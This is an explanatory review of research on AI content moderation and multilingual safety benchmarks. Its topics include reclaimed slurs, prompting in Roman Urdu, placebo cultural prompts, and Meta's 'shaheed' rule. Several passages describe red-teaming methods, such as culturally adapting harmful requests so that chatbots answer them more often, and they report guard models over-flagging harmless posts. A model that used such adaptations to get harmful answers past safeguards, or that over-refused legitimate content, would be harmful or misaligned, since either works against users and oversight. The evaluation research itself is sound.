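Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with pride or affection. A policy can exempt reclaimed uses, but a model then has to recognise them. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, assuming that its writer also belonged to the community. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the rest were derogatory.

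The clearest test of a written exception used ShieldGemma, a Google guard model that estimates the probability that a post violates a policy. Its standard hate-speech policy explicitly mentions racial slurs. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation.

| Average change in violation probability | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
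| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The exception lowered ShieldGemma's probabilities for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, and for the b-word it lowered them more for derogatory posts. The overall average fell more for reclaimed posts, which suggests some selectivity, but the same shift in log-odds changes a middling probability more than an extreme one. A shift that lowers 0.60 to 0.47 would lower 0.95 only to 0.92. The exception could therefore have shifted the log-odds equally for every post and still produced a larger average fall for reclaimed ones.

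ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This is still below the 0.74 that a system would score by calling every post reclaimed, because most of them were. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in sensitivity and warn that the model may now miss more real abuse.

The researchers gave the general-purpose models a longer prompt with definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and a smaller Llama-based model. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and both needed the definitions. The researchers could not add definitions to two other guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

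The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the writer belonged to the community. The shorter prompt did not, although the human labels are based on that assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this instruction rather than from the definitions. The statement added to ShieldGemma's policy did not identify the writer, so the model had to apply an exception for insiders without information about whether the writer was one.

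The definitions had a clearer effect on the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts. A reviewer could easily conclude from such an explanation that the model weighed the exception carefully, when it may only have repeated the prompt's vocabulary.

Written rules work better when the post itself shows whether they apply. When Gligorić and colleagues explained to GPT-4 the difference between using and mentioning hateful words, with examples and step-by-step reasoning, its d′ for distinguishing hate speech from counter-speech rose from about 2.2 to 2.9. Much of that counter-speech openly rejected the words it repeated. But whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on the writer's identity, which the text may not show.

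The audit tested only one set of definitions. It also used only 100 posts per slur, so a measured accuracy of 60% for one slur could be off by about 10 points either way. Community members often disagreed about the posts, so some of the labels are contested. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgement needed to moderate reclaimed language. Their results support this for definitions alone, but the audit did not test adding examples from the communities or information about each writer.

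### Ten examples in Roman Urdu

In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on 72,771 social media comments in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters without a standard spelling. Of these comments, 18% were labelled toxic. According to the abstract, Mistral 7B reached an F1 score of 0.67 when the prompt included labelled examples, compared with about 0.93 for a model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled comments. This would suggest that prompting works much less well than fine-tuning.

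The paper's tables, however, list 0.67 as the score of GPT-3.5 without examples. With five toxic and five harmless examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.86. The tables give no score for Mistral with examples.

The fine-tuning result comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026). The team trained Mistral 7B on 60% of the same corpus and reached an F1 score of 0.94 on a held-out 20%, or about 14,600 comments. The prompting study reports 728 batches of 100 comments, which would cover the whole corpus, so the two test sets overlap but are not the same. If the held-out comments were a random sample, this probably makes little difference.

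A more serious flaw is that the examples came from the batch being scored, so the prompt included the answers to 10 of every 100 comments. This can't explain most of the improvement, though. Even if GPT-3.5 labelled all ten correctly, it must have got about 90% of the others right, compared with an accuracy of 72% without examples.

The published averages also indicate which errors changed. Let *t* be the share of toxic comments that the model catches and *n* the share of harmless comments that it leaves alone. Then

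accuracy = 0.18*t* + 0.82*n*

and the published recall appears to be the average of *t* and *n*. Solving for both gives these approximate rates:

| Method | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 95% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5, ten examples | 88% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 90% | 2% |

The examples mainly led GPT-3.5 to flag fewer harmless comments. They may have shown it how much rudeness the annotators tolerated, which is not quite the same as understanding Pakistani culture. Fine-tuning was still better, especially at leaving harmless comments alone, but it used about 43,700 labelled comments. It beat ten examples by 0.08 in F1, much less than the 0.26 the abstract implies.

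The earlier paper also reports an F1 score of only 0.56 for Mistral before training. This is poor evidence about prompting, because the paper mentions no written instruction. It describes feeding each comment to the model and choosing the more likely class. In the same test, multilingual BERT, a small classifier, scored 0.15, which is what a system that flagged every comment would get.

### Prompts against trained classifiers in eight languages

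In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) made a broader comparison using four open models, of which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B performed best. Different prompts assigned a role, defined hate speech, mentioned cultural context or asked for step-by-step reasoning, among other things, and some included labelled examples. As a baseline, they fine-tuned two smaller classifiers on human-labelled data in each language.

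The experiments used two kinds of test. One consisted mostly of real tweets. The other was HateCheck, a set of short cases that researchers built to test particular skills, such as handling negation. The table gives the best F1 score for each approach.

| Language | Real-world test, fine-tuned | Real-world test, prompted | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
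| Portuguese | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| French | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Italian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Turkish | 0.93 | 0.82 | none | none |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

On the real-world tests, fine-tuning had a large lead only in Spanish and Turkish. Neither approach worked well in French or Hindi, where only 11% and 12% of the tweets are hateful and a system that flagged nothing would score about 0.47. The comparison slightly favours prompting, because its score is the best of many combinations of model and prompt, while the fine-tuned score is the better of two.

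On HateCheck, the prompted models scored higher than the fine-tuned classifiers in every language. The classifiers for French, Hindi and Arabic scored so low that they probably gave nearly every case the same label. Of the seven languages HateCheck covers, these three had the smallest shares of hateful tweets in their data, so their classifiers may have learned to flag very rarely. A classifier can evidently fit one collection of tweets well and still fail on hate speech that is written differently.

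Labelled examples raised Llama's best real-world score in seven of the eight languages but Qwen's in only four. The largest gain was in German, where both models' scores rose from 0.50 to about 0.78 on a dataset built to be difficult for classifiers. These results are broadly consistent with the meme study, in which examples helped far more reliably than instructions in the local language.

No style of prompt consistently worked best. When Llama was given examples, the prompt that worked best on real-world data varied by language. In three languages it asked for step-by-step reasoning, in three others it mentioned cultural context, in one it gave the model a role, and in another it included a definition. Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that each language often needs its own prompt, but some of these prompts probably did best by chance.

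They also found that a classifier needs 100 to 200 labelled examples to match prompting in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. A platform that can collect a few hundred good labels in a language may therefore do better to train a classifier than to keep refining a prompt, at least if it can only use models of this size.

### Does a country matter more than a house number?

If a model changes its verdict when told that the reader is Moroccan, it may be using knowledge of Morocco, or it may be reacting as it would to almost any added detail. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations with a placebo control, as in drug trials. They gave four models English multiple-choice questions about etiquette, cultural inference, everyday ethics and science, adding one personal detail at a time. Some details were cultural,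 such as a country, a name or a food. Others, such as a favourite planet, a programming language or a house number, were placebos.

Each kind of detail had 30 versions (30 countries, 30 house numbers and so on), and each version appeared in five wordings. For every question, the researchers counted how often the model chose each answer across the five wordings, then calculated how much these counts varied among the 30 versions. If house numbers had no effect on the model's answers, as they should not, the counts would be almost the same for all 30 house numbers.

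The answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural details. Llama changed up to 15 of its 50 science answers when the prompt mentioned a country or food, though neither should affect them. Naming India changed 7 answers, and mentioning biryani changed 14. One ethics question was about someone picking a neighbour's prized roses. Llama's answer was that this was acceptable when the prompt mentioned someone learning the programming language Groovy, but unacceptable when the language was Java. GPT-4's answers varied less overall, and mostly where the researchers expected.

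In an early version of the paper, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that prompt design alone did not make most models ready for culture-specific applications. In the abstract of the published version, they limit their doubts to models that are unstable when a prompt contains arbitrary details.

The placebo control measures how much answers change, not whether they improve. Suppose a model judges 70 of 100 posts correctly. Naming the right country changes 15 verdicts, correcting 12 and making 3 correct ones wrong, so the model now gets 79 right. Adding a house number also changes 15 verdicts, but it corrects 7 and makes 8 correct ones wrong, so the model gets 69 right. A moderation study would therefore need reliable human labels as well as the placebo.

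Later work suggests that the problem persists to some degree in stronger models. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) describes a similar control with GPT-4o and Claude on two rating tasks. Irrelevant details changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than demographic details did. But the demographic details had more systematic effects, so their influence was not just noise.

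Evidence is mixed on whether naming a group makes judgements more accurate. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) tested seven models on seven datasets and found that demographic details can improve results, but the effect depends heavily on the wording and the model family. Ghorbanpour and colleagues cite a study by Masud and others in which geographic cues brought hate-speech verdicts closer to regional views. Sun, Pei and colleagues tested nine models on politeness and offensiveness and reached the conclusion in their title, *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*. Without demographic details, most of the models agreed more closely with White participants than with others, so a platform that names no community may still be adopting one group's point of view.

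An average improvement could also hide harm to some groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) can detect this because it runs 23 open models with and without a demographic profile and compares their ratings with each group's ratings separately. It also repeats the test with a differently structured prompt to check whether the results depend on the format.

Another approach is to reverse the task. In *To Generate or Discriminate?*, Pandey, Saha and Choudhury argue that a model may do badly at answering as a member of a culture partly because generating an answer is harder than choosing between alternatives, and they propose an inverse form of demographic prompting. In *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*, Hossain, Roy and Das (2025) ran a crude test of this kind by asking models which of five regions a comment came from. A small DeepSeek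 model named the right region for 24% of the comments it had correctly identified as hateful, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. But the researchers had machine-translated the non-English comments into English, which may have removed the best clues to their origin, and the models were small and old.

### Knowledge that a prompt can bring out

Naming a community may help by getting the model to use knowledge it has but would otherwise not apply, as with the pumpkin question. Veselovsky and colleagues compared naming the country in English with relying on the local language alone. The gap reached 68 points for one small model in Bengali. For Gemma 2, it averaged 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version.

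The problem may be smaller than these gaps suggest. Some questions asked for a common name or city "here" without saying where "here" was. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions when the prompt gave no cultural context, which seems fairly sensible. A moderation system can often avoid this ambiguity because the platform may know an account's country and can include it in the prompt.

The researchers also found a way to reduce the stereotyping that comes with naming a country. As a model processes a question, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over questions with cultural context and over matching questions without it, and took the difference:

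*v* = average with context − average without context

They then added a multiple of *v* to the model's internal numbers while it answered a question that named no country. The answers became more local but stayed as varied as before, and they were less stereotyped than when the prompt named the country. A direction calculated from questions about names also worked for questions about cities and in other languages.

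This is strong evidence that the knowledge was already in the model, since *v* contains no list of local facts. It could matter for debunkers who say *amrit* in mockery. But the study didn't test moderation, and the method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of closed models usually don't have.

### What stronger models might change

None of the moderation experiments above used a leading 2026 model, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the best current systems would perform. Even the Roman Urdu and reclaimed-slur studies, both from 2026, used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and open models of a similar age.

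In the older experiments, irrelevant details in prompts affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, and larger models made better use of cultural knowledge without a reminder. Careful choice of tone, role and wording may therefore matter less with newer models. They may also need fewer examples to work out a platform's standards, although some examples can still help because those standards can be arbitrary.

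Adding facts about the post to the prompt can help a model judge comments. "What a voice!" may be praise under one music video and ridicule under another, and the comment alone doesn't show which. A description of the video raised d′, a measure of how well a model separates toxic from harmless comments, by about 0.2 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was much better at the task overall. A platform can supply such facts automatically, for example by having a model summarise each video or by retrieving notes on local references.

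The writer's identity is harder to supply. An exception for reclaimed slurs would be easier to apply if the prompt included the writer's race or sexual orientation, but platforms often do not know this, and many users would not want them to guess. If platforms relied on what users wrote in their profiles, people who wanted to use a slur as an insult could claim to belong to the group it targets.

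## Translated and native benchmarks compared

In the one closely matched comparison, chatbots gave more harmful answers to requests built around local details than to translated ones. Translated benchmarks may therefore make models look safer than they are. But that comparison, like many multilingual safety tests, measures whether a chatbot answers harmful requests, while content moderation depends on whether a model judges people's posts correctly.

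### Answering a request and judging a post

A test of answering measures how often a chatbot helps with harmful requests, while a test of judging measures how often a model's verdict on a text matches that of informed people. The Tunisian student's post, "Allahu akbar, j'ai eu mon bac!", could appear only in a test of judging because it doesn't ask for anything.

Tests of chatbot answers and tests of moderation reward different behaviour. A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of harmful requests, but a moderation system that cautious would remove every post. Tests of answers are still indirect evidence about moderation, since a model that does not recognise a local fraud when asked to help with it may not recognise it in a post either. But a chatbot may recognise the fraud and help anyway, which is not a failure of cultural knowledge.

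### How a translated test can mislead

A translated test covers only the harms that its original authors thought of. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. One of these, IndoSafety, has seven Indonesian categories of harm that widely used Western lists lack, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. A test translated from English into Indonesian would miss these harms.

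Translated wording can also differ from what people type. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

Translation sometimes changes the meaning of a test item. MultiJail is a set of 315 harmful English requests that its developers translated into nine languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers rated all the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, and 11% had notable problems or worse. One translation turned a phrase about starting a car without its key into one about warming the car up. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but the test may record a chatbot's explanation as a safety failure. Translation can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

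Developers may also drop items that do not translate well. According to Mustafa and Wu, SafetyBench left out a category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically. This avoided unreliable labels but also removed questions where culture mattered.

### Five hundred matched pairs in four languages

In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) tried to isolate the effect of cultural adaptation. They started with harmful requests from existing, mostly English datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate them into Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, with 500 requests per language.

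To make the adapted versions, a language model kept the intent of each seed and replaced details such as the target, place and method with slots. It then filled the slots with material that experts had collected from local news, laws and online communities. The experts also reviewed the finished requests. Each adapted request therefore has a translated counterpart with the same seed and harm category.

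Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions, and GPT-4.1 classified each answer as harmful or not. GPT-4.1 also scored each request for completeness (how many of the details expected for its harm category it contains) and cultural depth (how much local context it has).

| | Harmful answers, translated | Harmful answers, adapted | Rise in completeness (scale of 0–5) | Rise in cultural depth (scale of 0–3) |
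|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 0.44 | 1.70 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 0.49 | 2.36 |

Adapted requests drew more harmful answers in all 16 combinations of language and model. The rise averaged 9.3 percentage points and ranged from 2.6 to 18.6. With 500 requests per version, a rise of two or three points in one combination could easily be due to chance, but most of the rises were much larger.

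Adapting the requests also changed which model looked safest. On translated requests, Google's Gemma 3 gave the fewest harmful answers in all four languages. On adapted ones, Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers less often than Gemma in Korean (30.6% against 34.4%) and Thai (33.5% against 40.2%). The Korean difference is within the margin of error, but a platform that used only the translated test might have chosen the wrong model for Thai.

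Harmful answers rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. Each category had only about 42 requests per language, so even the largest exception, a 15.5-point fall for Korean misinformation, may be partly chance. These samples are too small to support Choi and colleagues' interpretation of the differences between categories as national risk profiles.

### Culture or just more detail?

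The adapted requests were more complete as well as more local, and a more complete request might draw a more harmful answer in any culture. But completeness alone does not explain the pattern, because it rose least in Thai, where harmful answers rose most, and most in Japanese, where harmful answers rose least.

Differences in cultural depth do not explain the effect on answers well either. Depth rose most in Khmer, where the effect was below average, and least in Thai, but four languages are too few to settle the question. The depth scores also add little independent evidence, because the researchers made the adapted requests by inserting local material.

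Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a third version of each request, with equally specific details from an unrelated country. If models gave as many harmful answers to Korean requests with Thai details as to those with Korean details, specificity would probably be the cause.

The study has other limits. Its models are small by 2026 standards. A machine wrote the adapted requests from mostly English seeds, so they are not a fully native benchmark. The paper reports no human check of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the answers, and local details may affect those verdicts.

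*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a Korean test that combines text and images. The paper adapted an existing English benchmark, and one model's rate of harmful answers rose from 37.4% to 40.1%. The rise may be small because only 8% to 10% of the English requests contained anything cultural to adapt.

KSAFE-MM also has a part about Korean issues, and nine of the 12 models gave harmful answers less often there than on the general part. Kim and colleagues do not attribute this difference to culture, because the two parts use different topics, images and templates. The same caution applies when a culture-specific test is harder. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT gave harmful answers 53% of the time on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark based on local values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also used more adversarial prompts.

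### Judging requests in Southeast Asia

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, come closer to moderation because they tested whether models can label a text as safe or harmful. The benchmark covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. It has three parts:

- general requests from English benchmarks, which Google's software translated and native speakers edited
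- requests about 1,338 local topics, which native speakers wrote in safe and harmful pairs on the same subject
- requests about local taboos, which a language model composed in English from lists of things not to do, and which professionals then translated

The table averages the published scores of 24 models and moderation services. Each score is the area under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. Random guessing would score the percentage of requests in each part that are harmful, so the parts have different baselines.

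| | Guessing | English | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 58 | 88 | 82 |
| Local topics | 50 | 95 | 88 |
| Local taboos | 22 | 52 | 46 |

Scores fell by about six points in each part when the language changed from English to the local one. The models did better on the native-written local topics than on the general requests, even though guessing would score lower on the local topics. Native authorship alone therefore does not make a test hard, and a festival or a politician's name is evidently not much of an obstacle when the intent is clear.

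Scores on taboos were much lower, partly because fewer of those requests were harmful and partly because people disagreed about them. Thais, for example, may disagree about whether criticism of the royal family is acceptable. Four local annotators labelled each request as safe, sensitive or harmful, and "sensitive" also covered cases without a clear majority. In the end, 52% of the taboo requests were classed as sensitive.

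Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive requests as safe in their main results. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 44% of non-harmful taboo requests in English and 59% in the local languages. Without the sensitive requests, these rates fall to 19% and 36%. Much of the apparent error in English therefore comes from requests whose labels are contested. But even for clearly safe requests, the rate of wrongful flags was nearly twice as high in the local languages as in English.

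The three models examined usually scored sensitive requests confidently as either safe or harmful. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the disputes that most need local review.

Results for individual languages can be very fragile. The Burmese taboo set contains only eight distinct harmful requests, each in English and Burmese. With the same eight harmful requests in English, Llama Guard 3's F1 score was 0.17 when the sensitive requests were included and 0.63 when they were left out.

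A low false positive rate can also be misleading by itself. OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged none of the general requests in Burmese, because it flagged nothing, including the 349 harmful ones.

Tasawong and colleagues also prompted three models to consider the norms of the relevant country. Scores on taboo requests in local languages rose by 7.3 points for SEA-LION, a version of Gemma with extra training on regional text, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They conclude that the instruction works only when the model already has regional knowledge. That is plausible, but they did not test the instruction on ordinary Gemma, so the difference may come from the model family rather than the regional training.

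Even here, the models judged requests to a chatbot rather than posts, and the native labels do not always match a platform's rules. For example, the annotators gave a harmful label to a request to mock a Thai museum as creepy and not worth visiting, but few platforms would remove a rude museum review.

### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the matched comparison, contains tests for ten countries, each in one language. Language models with web search proposed local harms and taboos and drafted the items, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones. Each country's test has 450 disguised harmful requests, some about local crimes such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that many South Korean tenants pay. It also has 100 everyday requests that mention a taboo in passing. In a Turkish example,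 someone asking for help with a larger task mentions planning to throw away bread, which many people in Turkey consider disrespectful.

When a short request was mainly about a taboo act, ten leading models recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average. When the same taboo was a minor detail of a longer request, the average fell to 49.9%, and every model did worse. Since the taboos were the same, much of this failure probably occurred because the models didn't apply knowledge they had.

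Neither percentage is a moderation error rate, because a model doing moderation is asked directly whether something is wrong. But a post's meaning may depend on a single word in a long video transcript, so a test should include posts whose cultural cue is easy to miss.

Recognition of the hidden taboos averaged 70% for the United States and 38% for India. The benchmark can't separate the effects of country and language, because each country has only one main language. When the researchers varied the language, English prompts gave better results for non-European languages and worse ones for European languages. This gives some support for translation, but only for noticing taboos in requests.

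*XL-SafetyBench* also shows why a refusal rate needs a second measure. It separates proper refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies, and counts neither as harmful answers. Among 27 models that local developers had built for particular countries, seven gave harmful answers to fewer than 35% of the disguised requests. Four of those seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals, so their low rates reflected an inability to follow the request more than safety.

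### Why guardrails weaken across languages

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail to ask why the same chatbot is safer in some languages than in others. They tested 61 configurations of 16 models in ten languages, with ten attempts per request, and collected 1.9 million answers. They then fitted a statistical model of a kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

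P(safe answer) = σ( *a* × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)] )

Here θ is the chatbot's general safety, δ adjusts it for the language, β is the request's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. The factor *a* sets how sharply a request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

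Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the worst translations had an outsized effect. The researchers found six severe mistranslations among the 50 requests with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance. Native speakers examined 30 requests with extreme τ and perfect translations, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, some of the 12 referred to American institutions, and others seemed less threatening in the target language.

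This finding doesn't show that translated benchmarks are adequate, because it concerns differences among items that were all originally in English, most of them translated well. Even an accurate translation doesn't replace an American scam with a local one. The study can't measure the effect of leaving out local harms, because every harm in MultiJail also appears in its English-language sources.

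English was not always the safest language. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok, whose rate of harmful answers averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Many configurations are the same model at different randomness settings, so 22 overstates the number of independent cases. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second benchmark, and poor comprehension explained little of Grok's result. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that a model is at least as safe in English as in other languages.

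GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless. In one, the writer asks how to stop criminals from using their credit card. MultiJail counts a chatbot's refusal to answer this as safe, but a moderation test should count it as an error.

### What 37 benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of its design. The 27 safety benchmarks averaged 1.44 for reporting results by language, 0.93 for measuring false positives (wrongful refusals or flags), 0.81 for local harm categories and 0.44 for dialects and mixed languages. Five measured false positives systematically, and seven did not address them. Only one reported use in production.

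The review includes tests of whether chatbots answer harmful requests, such as MultiJail, and tests of whether models can judge content, such as AfriHate, a collection of labelled hate speech in 15 African languages. Its averages therefore describe multilingual safety testing as a whole, not just moderation tests.

Some of the omissions matter. In RabakBench, a test for Singapore, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.79 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.02 in Tamil. An average would hide how poorly it did in Tamil. In another test, filters that treated unusual text as an attack blocked 87% of harmless queries in Bengali and 98% of those in mixed languages.

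Systems can perform well even in languages with little data. In a series of hate-speech competitions, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, and 0.81 in English. Annotators agreed with one another more often on the Bodo posts, so careful labeling may have helped.

The review's own scores are approximate. Two raters gave the same score in only 51% of the cases they both assessed, although 92% of their scores were within one point of each other. Mustafa and Wu also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown to what extent better benchmarks improve moderation on real platforms.

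### What a moderation test should contain

Neither SEA-SafeguardBench nor XL-SafetyBench compares different uses of the same sacred word in posts. A moderation test should make this comparison, because a model that reacts only to the word will then get some of the posts wrong. The invented posts below all use *amrit*, and the verdicts assume a policy that bans false health claims and attacks on religious groups.

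| Type of speech | Post | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Devotional | A worshipper gives thanks for the *amrit* she received at a temple | Allowed |
| Promotional | A seller says his cow-urine *amrit* cures diabetes | Violation |
| Hostile | A man tells Muslim neighbours to drink *amrit* or leave India | Violation |
| Reporting | A newspaper says that police seized bottles labelled *amrit* | Allowed |
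| Debunking | A doctor reverently praises an *amrit* so powerful that none of his patients came back | Allowed |

Native speakers should collect real posts where they can and write others to fill the gaps, in the scripts, spellings and mixtures of languages that people actually use. Where possible, each violating post should be paired with an allowed post on the same subject, as in SEA-SafeguardBench. Models should judge each post alone and with the context a platform would have, such as the speaker's profile.

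About ten local people from different religious and political groups should judge separately what the writer of each post is doing and whether the post breaks the written policy. Their answers then show whether they disagree about the meaning or about the rule. Researchers should keep every answer in the test data. They can calculate error rates from posts with near-unanimous labels. For contested posts, researchers should report how often the model flags them and whether its confidence falls, without counting either verdict as an error.

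Researchers should report false positive and false negative rates for each language and type of speech, because an overall figure can look good even when a model removes most counter-speech. They should also count unusable replies separately.

The test should also use the threshold the platform plans to use. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, not the usual 0.5. A balanced test does not show how common each type of post is on the platform, so estimating precision requires a separate random sample of its posts.

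### Why 20 debunking posts are too few

Suppose a test has 20 debunking posts and a model wrongly flags four of them. The measured false positive rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. The true rate could be tolerable or disastrous. More posts narrow the range:

| Debunking posts | Wrongly flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
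| 250 | 50 | 15% to 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18% to 23% |

A model that makes no mistakes on 20 posts may still have a substantial error rate. If its true error rate were 14%, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. If one model wrongly flags four of 20 posts and another wrongly flags eight, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

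These calculations assume that the posts are independent. In practice, a model that misunderstands one word may misjudge every post that contains it. A common approximation is

effective number of posts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

where *n* is the number of posts, *m* is the number per word and *r* is the correlation between errors on the same word. If *r* is 0.1, 250 posts about ten words are worth only about 74 independent posts. Spread over 50 words, they are worth about 179. The same reasoning applies to posts by the same author, so a test should draw on many debunkers.

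A test with 250 posts of each of the five types would need 1,250 posts per language, or 12,500 judgements if ten annotators labelled each post. At a minute per judgement and the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid, the labels would cost about $3,750 per language. Finding enough debunking posts may be harder than paying for the labels, since only six of Khan and colleagues' 30 cow-urine videos were debunking videos.

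## What happens on real platforms

Evidence from real platforms comes from records of decisions and from testimony by users, moderators and engineers. Records can show which rule or system caused a mistake, and testimony can explain why such mistakes happen, even in languages for which companies publish no records. Neither source gives an error rate for Tamil or Swahili, nor does Meta's claim that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people.

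### A ban built on an English word

"Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific that many other languages have borrowed. People use it for soldiers who die in war, for victims of accidents, disasters and political violence, and sometimes for men who die while committing terrorist attacks. In some Muslim communities it is also a first name and a surname. English has no equivalent, and the usual translation is "martyr".

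For years, Meta removed any post that used the word "shaheed" for someone on its list of dangerous individuals, but allowed the word for anyone else. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, explains how the rule worked. Meta, which set up the Board to review its moderation decisions, has to respond to opinions like this one but does not have to follow them.

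Meta presumed that "shaheed" always expressed praise because "martyr", its English translation, usually has positive connotations. Meta's policy banned praise of anyone on its list. The policy normally lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn listed individuals, but Meta did not apply those exceptions to this word. A newspaper that quoted a listed militant's family calling him "shaheed" therefore broke the rule. Each removal also brought a severe strike, which moves an account more quickly towards suspension. Users could not check who was on the list because Meta keeps it private.

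Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Some of the removed posts did praise terrorists, so the volume of removals indicates how widely Meta applied the rule but not how often the rule was wrong.

Meta acknowledged that the word had several meanings and that it was probably removing a good deal of harmless speech, particularly by Arabic speakers, so the ban did not result from a lack of knowledge. Meta had begun to review the rule in 2020, but the review ended without agreement. One concern was whether moderators could judge intent post by post at Meta's scale. A model fluent in every Arabic dialect would have enforced the same ban. It might have removed more harmless posts than a weaker system, because it would have found more of the posts the ban covered.

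Classifiers could also have learned the ban. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024), its response to the Board, explains that reviewers' decisions help train its automated systems. Reviewers who followed the rule would have labelled news reports containing the word as violations. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat "shaheed" next to a listed name as sufficient evidence of a violation.

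In a joint comment to the Board, the digital-rights group EFF argued that automated removal of such words was neither necessary nor proportionate. Other comments warned that a looser rule could normalise terrorist groups and increase violence. The Board received 101 public comments, 72 of them from the United States and Canada and 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It also held roundtables for three regions where people use the word.

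### The test that replaced the ban

The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post also does at least one of the following:

- shows a weapon
- states an intention to use or carry a weapon, or encourages others to
- refers to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack
- breaks another rule, for example by glorifying the person's violence

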